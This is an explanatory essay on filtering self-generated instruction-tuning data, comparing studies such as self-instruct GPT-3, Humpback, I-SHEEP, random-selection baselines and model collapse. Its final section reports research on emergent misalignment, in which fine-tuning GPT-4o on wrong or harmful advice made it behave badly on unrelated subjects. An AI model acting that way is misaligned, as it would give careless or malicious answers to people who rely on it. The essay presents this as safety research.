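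The best evidence that a filter is unnecessary comes from training GPT-3 on data it generated itself. This raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, although nearly half of the audited pairs had a fault. GPT-3 scored slightly lower, 37.9, when Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on 50,000 examples from PromptSource, a human-written collection of language tasks. Adding the generated pairs to another human-written training set raised the score from 49.5 to 51.6.

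GPT-3's training data had already passed the rules on length, keywords and overlap, so these results don't show that it could do without any filter. The remaining faults may still have done harm. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on samples of different sizes, human ratings of its answers to 252 new instructions nearly stopped improving after 16,000 instructions, and gains on academic language tasks levelled off after a few hundred. However, replacing the answers in the training data with InstructGPT's gave a further 10 percent gain in the human ratings.

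GPT-3 had apparently learned most of what it could from pairs of this quality, while better answers still helped. A filter can remove bad answers but can't supply better ones, and Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the good answers alone.

### Humpback's useless unselected data

Li and colleagues trained Humpback on web passages with generated instructions. To test the effect of selection, they fine-tuned a small LLaMA model on sets of increasing size and had GPT-4 compare its answers with Text-Davinci-003's. Adding unselected pairs did not raise the win rate, but adding pairs that the model had scored at least 4 out of 5 did, and using only pairs with at least 4.5 raised it further. When the researchers left the human-written examples out of the training set, adding more unselected data sometimes made the model worse.

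Humpback's pool was much dirtier than GPT-3's, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Only about 20 percent of the pairs in Li and colleagues' labelled sample were good, compared with 54 percent of GPT-3's. Even GPT-3's wrong answers usually looked like answers, whereas many of Humpback's passages were advertisements or blog posts, which taught the model the wrong sort of reply. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to respond, faults of form should do more damage than errors of fact. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

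The selected pairs also stayed useful for longer. Models with 7 and 65 billion parameters were both still improving at 40,000 pairs. Li and colleagues summarised the effect of data size with the formula

win rate = α log N + C

where N is the number of examples and α measures how quickly the model improves as N grows. They estimated α at 6.95 for Humpback's selected data, 4.43 for the human-written Open Assistant data and 1.99 for Alpaca's. The comparison flatters Humpback a little, because its training set also included Open Assistant examples. On their own, the selected web pairs did no better than the human examples, and the large gains came from using both.

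### I-SHEEP's mixed first round

I-SHEEP provides a comparison on a base model's own instructions and answers. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-72B once on its filtered pairs and once on unfiltered ones:

| Test | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, every requirement met | 35.7% | 33.6% |
| AlpacaEval, win rate in general chat | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| MT-Bench, graded conversations | 6.4 of 10 | 7.8 of 10 |
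| HumanEval, programming | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| MBPP, programming | 51.2% | 48.4% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 60.8% | 71.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | 50.7% | 51.9% |

The filter's advantages are small, at 11 of 541 prompts on IFEval and about 11 of 805 on AlpacaEval. The two large differences favour the unfiltered data, but they are probably weak evidence about filtering. Liang and colleagues tried five other filters in the first round, including two other versions of self-scoring, and all of them gave between 70.9 and 71.5 percent on TriviaQA. The 60.8 percent score is therefore specific to one run, and it is still above the base model's 58.1.

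The MT-Bench result looks similar. The model trained on filtered data averaged 7.8 for its first reply in a conversation but only 5.1 for its second. One round later, with the same filter, the second reply averaged 7.6. All the training pairs were single exchanges, so the model was not trained on second replies, and its scores on them varied widely from round to round.

"Unfiltered" can mean that a developer has removed the self-scoring, the simple rules, or both. In an experiment on the score threshold, Liang and colleagues included one setting that kept the rules but switched off self-scoring, and another that switched off both. By the third round, performance tended to rise with the threshold, and they judged thresholds from 6 to 9 workable.

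Self-scoring seems not to have improved the IFEval score in the first round, since the rules alone also gave 35.7 percent. If the unfiltered run in the table used no rules either, the rules account for the whole two-point gain.

### Using the answer as a hint

A faulty answer does less harm if the model isn't trained to imitate it. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions from topic names alone, such as "Abstract Algebra", along with reasoning and an answer for each. One version of the model, the student, was given only the question and wrote its own solution. Another version, the teacher, was also given the generated reasoning and answer, and predicted next-token probabilities at each point in the student's solution. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

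The teacher is a slowly moving average of the student. After each training step, its weights become

new teacher = 0.95 × old teacher + 0.05 × student

so a single bad batch hardly changes it. Without this averaging, the method gained almost nothing.

Two filters check the questions. The first keeps a question only if the model reaches the generated answer again without seeing it, both from the original question and from a paraphrase. This removes many ambiguous questions and unreliable answers. The second has the student attempt the question several times and drops it if every attempt gives the generated answer, because the student has little left to learn from it.

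Sick and colleagues added the filters one at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects:

| Training | MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| No filters | 42.7% |
| Answer must be reproducible | 45.4% |
| Also drop questions the student always gets right | 47.7% |

Training on unfiltered data raised the score by 5.2 points, and the two filters added 2.7 and 2.3 more. About half of the total gain came from filtering. The final score varied by only about 0.8 points between runs, so both filters probably helped.

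The starting model was Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that already followed instructions, so the filter comparison did not test a weakly aligned model. The low starting score is a little misleading because the model had to answer without reasoning first. When it could reason, it scored 69.9 percent before training and 71.1 percent after, so much of the ten-point gain may be knowledge the model could already reach by reasoning. Sick and colleagues also applied the full method to a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and raised its average on four benchmarks from 66.7 to 72.7 percent, but they did not repeat the filter comparison on that model.

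In another experiment, they switched off both filters and deliberately replaced some of the answers with wrong ones:

| Answers replaced | Ordinary fine-tuning | On-Policy Self-Training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| 25% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 33.1% | 40.8% |

With three quarters of the answers replaced, ordinary fine-tuning left the model 4.4 points below its starting score, while the hint method still gained 3.3 points. On a question with four options, the answers stop carrying information at about this replacement rate, because each option would appear a quarter of the time if the unreplaced answers were all right and the wrong ones were spread evenly over the other three options.

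The hint method scored 40.8 percent, close to the 40.6 percent it scored when the teacher got no hint. It seems to tolerate bad answers because the teacher can largely ignore them, not because the teacher can extract something useful from them. Ordinary fine-tuning has no way to ignore bad answers, but replacing a quarter of the answers still lowered its score by less than a point.

In the same paper, Sick and colleagues compared training methods on the same generated data, apparently after filtering. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 38.3 percent, no better than the 38.8 percent it reached without filters. The second filter may be partly responsible. It drops the questions that the student always gets right, leaving harder ones whose generated answers are more likely to be wrong, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to copy those answers.

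### Random selection as a rival

A filter can also look useful because nobody compared it with picking pairs at random. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared random selection with six methods that need no stronger model. One pool was OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, mostly generated by models, and the other was about 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT. From each pool, each method chose 10,000 examples to fine-tune Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and the researchers also made five random selections.

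Testing six methods on two models and two pools gives 24 average scores. Five beat the best of the corresponding random selections, and ten fell below the worst. If the methods were no different from random selection, about four of each would be expected. On this evidence, elaborate selection was more likely to lower scores than to raise them.

One of the six methods, SelectIT, has the model rate each pair from 1 to 5, much as Humpback does. Its results were within the random range three times and below it once. Selecting by instruction-following difficulty (IFD) gave results below the range three times out of four. IFD favoured short instructions, averaging 42 tokens in OpenHermes, because short texts tend to have high perplexity.

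Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They selected 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million to train Llama 2 7B, and averaged the results on seven benchmarks. Random selection that drew evenly from each source scored 47.5, compared with 35.7 for IFD and 36.6 for choosing the examples with the highest perplexity. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) reports that random selection often does better than choosing difficult examples, and that half of the data is usually enough to match training on all of it.

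Ivison and colleagues found one method that consistently beat random selection. It takes a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the target tasks and picks the candidates whose representations inside the model are most similar to those of the examples. With 326,000 selected candidates, it scored 50.9, about the same as training on the whole pool. But this method selects for relevance and needs examples of the tasks. When the researchers used general chat questions instead, it still scored well on the first pool, at 50.4. On a second pool, with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 67.3, while random selection scored about 74.7.

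These results are a serious objection to complicated filters, but they come from data that were already fairly clean. ChatGPT had written the answers in one of Xia and colleagues' pools, and Ivison and colleagues used the sources behind two carefully built open assistants. A random selection has the same share of good pairs as its pool, so it does well when the pool is good. The precision formula shows how much a filter as accurate as Humpback's retrained judge could add to three pools:

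| Good pairs in the pool | After random selection | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 54% | 54% | 84% |
| 20% | 20% | 52% |

In the cleanest pool, the judge can improve the data by only four points, which a slight loss of variety could cancel out. In the other two pools, it improves the data by about 30 points. These figures depend on the judge being equally accurate on every pool, which is doubtful, but the pattern agrees with the experiments. Humpback's selection made a large difference in a pool that was mostly bad, and selecting SelfCodeAlign's programs with tests worked better than selecting them at random when only a quarter of the programs passed.

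Filtering can also help with data from a strong model. Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, had ChatGPT write questions and answers on school and university subjects. For each question, a program retrieved three Wikipedia passages, and the filter dropped the pair if they weren't relevant. They then trained LLaMA 13B on three datasets with and without the filter:

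| Pairs before filtering | Pairs after filtering | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 15,000 | +1.7 points |
| 60,000 | 37,000 | +1.9 points |
| 107,000 | 66,000 | +1.7 points |

The filtered sets gave better results even though they were much smaller. Larger sets generally helped in these experiments, so their smaller size can't explain the gain. The filter checked only whether Wikipedia covered the question's subject, so it may have worked by removing obscure or badly posed questions rather than by catching wrong answers.

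Training the newer LLaMA 2 13B on the filtered pairs in random order did not raise its MMLU score, which was 55.0 percent before training and 54.8 percent after. Lee and colleagues suggest that noise does more harm as the student's ability approaches the teacher's. If so, self-alignment is the hardest case, because the student and teacher are equally capable. But the stronger student may instead have had less to learn from ChatGPT. Putting easier material first and mixing the subjects raised the score to 57.7 percent, a bigger effect than the filter had on the older model.

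### What filtering costs

A filter that evaluates each pair separately can narrow the dataset in ways that testing only general chat would miss. Ivison and colleagues' model scored 57.4 in general chat when trained on 326,000 examples selected by IFD, and 43.2 when trained on a balanced random selection. On SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, it scored 17.0 with IFD and 87.9 with random selection.

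Xia and colleagues tried to restore variety by grouping similar examples and choosing the highest-scoring ones from each group. When they selected by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, grouping raised the average on OpenHermes from 47.6 to 52.5 for Llama3 and from 54.0 to 57.2 for Qwen2. Grouping helped little when they selected by the model's own ratings. Choosing long examples from each group worked better than any of the six methods for Llama3, with averages of 56.2 and 55.5 on the two pools. But length is a poor measure of quality, and the same approach was no better than random selection for Qwen2.

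Filters that check correctness also favour easy tasks. Suppose a model generates equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones right. A perfect filter on its answers keeps 90 easy pairs for every 20 hard ones, so the share of hard tasks falls from 50 to 18 percent. Now suppose the model has to get the right answer in three independent attempts, roughly as in Sick and colleagues' check with a paraphrase. It does so on 73 percent of the easy tasks and 0.8 percent of the hard ones, so hard tasks make up about 1 percent of the remaining correct pairs.

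Sick and colleagues' second filter counteracts this by removing the easiest questions. Another remedy is to give the model more attempts and keep one correct answer per task. In the example, ten attempts produce at least one correct answer to 89 percent of the hard tasks, so the final set is nearly balanced again. This requires ten times as much generation and a way to identify correct answers.

Losing data is often the smallest of these drawbacks, because a model can usually write more. But more data sometimes helps. Llama3 averaged 57.2 percent after training on all of OpenHermes, and no more than 54.0 percent after training on 10,000 random examples. If a filter discards most of a fixed collection, such as a company's own documents, the data it keeps has to be good enough to make up for the loss.

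### Repeated rounds and model collapse

When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, small losses of variety can accumulate. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. The text got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10 percent of the original data in each round made the decline much smaller.

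Rare types of answer are the first to disappear from a sample. If a type appears once in 10,000 pairs on average, a sample of 10,000 misses it 37 percent of the time. If a filter then keeps only 1,000 pairs, the chance that the type is missing rises to about 90 percent, even if the filter is no more likely to reject it than any other type. A model trained from scratch on such a sample could not recover what was missing.

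Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. They kept the original data and added each new generation's output to it, and their models no longer deteriorated steadily. In a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate the difference. Call the error after the first round c. After n rounds,

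error when replacing the data = c × n

error when accumulating the data = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacing the data gives an error of 10c, while accumulating it gives about 1.55c. Each new dataset is a smaller part of the pool, so its errors have less effect.

I-SHEEP appears to contradict this, since pooling the data from all rounds gave worse results than using only the latest round's data. But its pool contained no large body of human text to preserve, and the oldest data came from the untuned base model and were probably the worst. I-SHEEP also starts each round of training from the original base model, which retains what it learned from human text.

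Some of the benefit of repeated rounds may come from generating more data in total. When Liang and colleagues had the base model generate 20,000 pairs at once, it scored 39.4 percent on IFEval after one round, compared with 37.3 percent after two rounds of 10,000. But three rounds of 10,000 reached 41.2 percent, while one round of 30,000 reached only 38.1 percent. In Sick and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at 47.7 percent after seven rounds and was 46.2 percent after both 12 and 20, so the model stopped improving but did not collapse.

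Filtering is another possible defence. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied when a verifier can make generated data safe to train on. In their simplified problem, every example has one of two labels and the generator gets some of them wrong at random. With g, r and f as in the precision formula, but for labels instead of pairs, training on enough selected data succeeds if

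r × g > f × (1 − g)

More than half of the kept labels must be right for the random errors to cancel out with enough data. If only 20 percent of the labels are right before filtering, the verifier must accept right labels more than four times as often as wrong ones. Humpback's retrained judge barely meets this requirement, accepting 44 percent of right labels and 10 percent of wrong ones.

The condition is encouraging because it allows a fairly poor verifier. But it relies on errors being random, and a model's misconceptions are not. Sick and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their check, which will pass an error that the model makes consistently.

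### Wrong answers and safety

Average scores can also hide a change in how a model behaves. For example, a model trained on insecure code can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is a form of emergent misalignment. How strictly a developer should filter depends largely on how many bad answers it takes to cause this.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice mixed in different proportions. Broader misalignment appeared once the incorrect share reached between 25 and 75 percent, depending on the subject. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with GPT-4o in coding, finance, health and law. With only 10 to 25 percent incorrect data, the model performed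 much worse in the subject itself. At least half of the data had to be correct for it to perform well consistently, and even then it was rarely as safe as the original GPT-4o.

In GPT-3's dataset, 42 percent of the answers were wrong, which is within the range where OpenAI's researchers saw misalignment, but the two cases are only loosely comparable. GPT-4o could normally have given the right advice, so training it on harmful advice may have taught it to act like someone careless or malicious. A weak model that gets a date wrong is usually giving its most likely answer, and training on that answer does not necessarily suggest bad intent. OpenAI's experiments also used a model that had already been through safety training, and a base model may react differently.

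A low overall error rate may be unsafe if the errors cluster. Suppose 5 percent of a dataset's answers are wrong, but 60 percent of its medical answers are. The overall share is far below OpenAI's range, while the medical share is well inside it. The experiments don't show which share matters more, because the researchers generally trained on one subject at a time. A developer can at least measure the error rate for each risky subject separately and test the trained model on questions unrelated to its training data.
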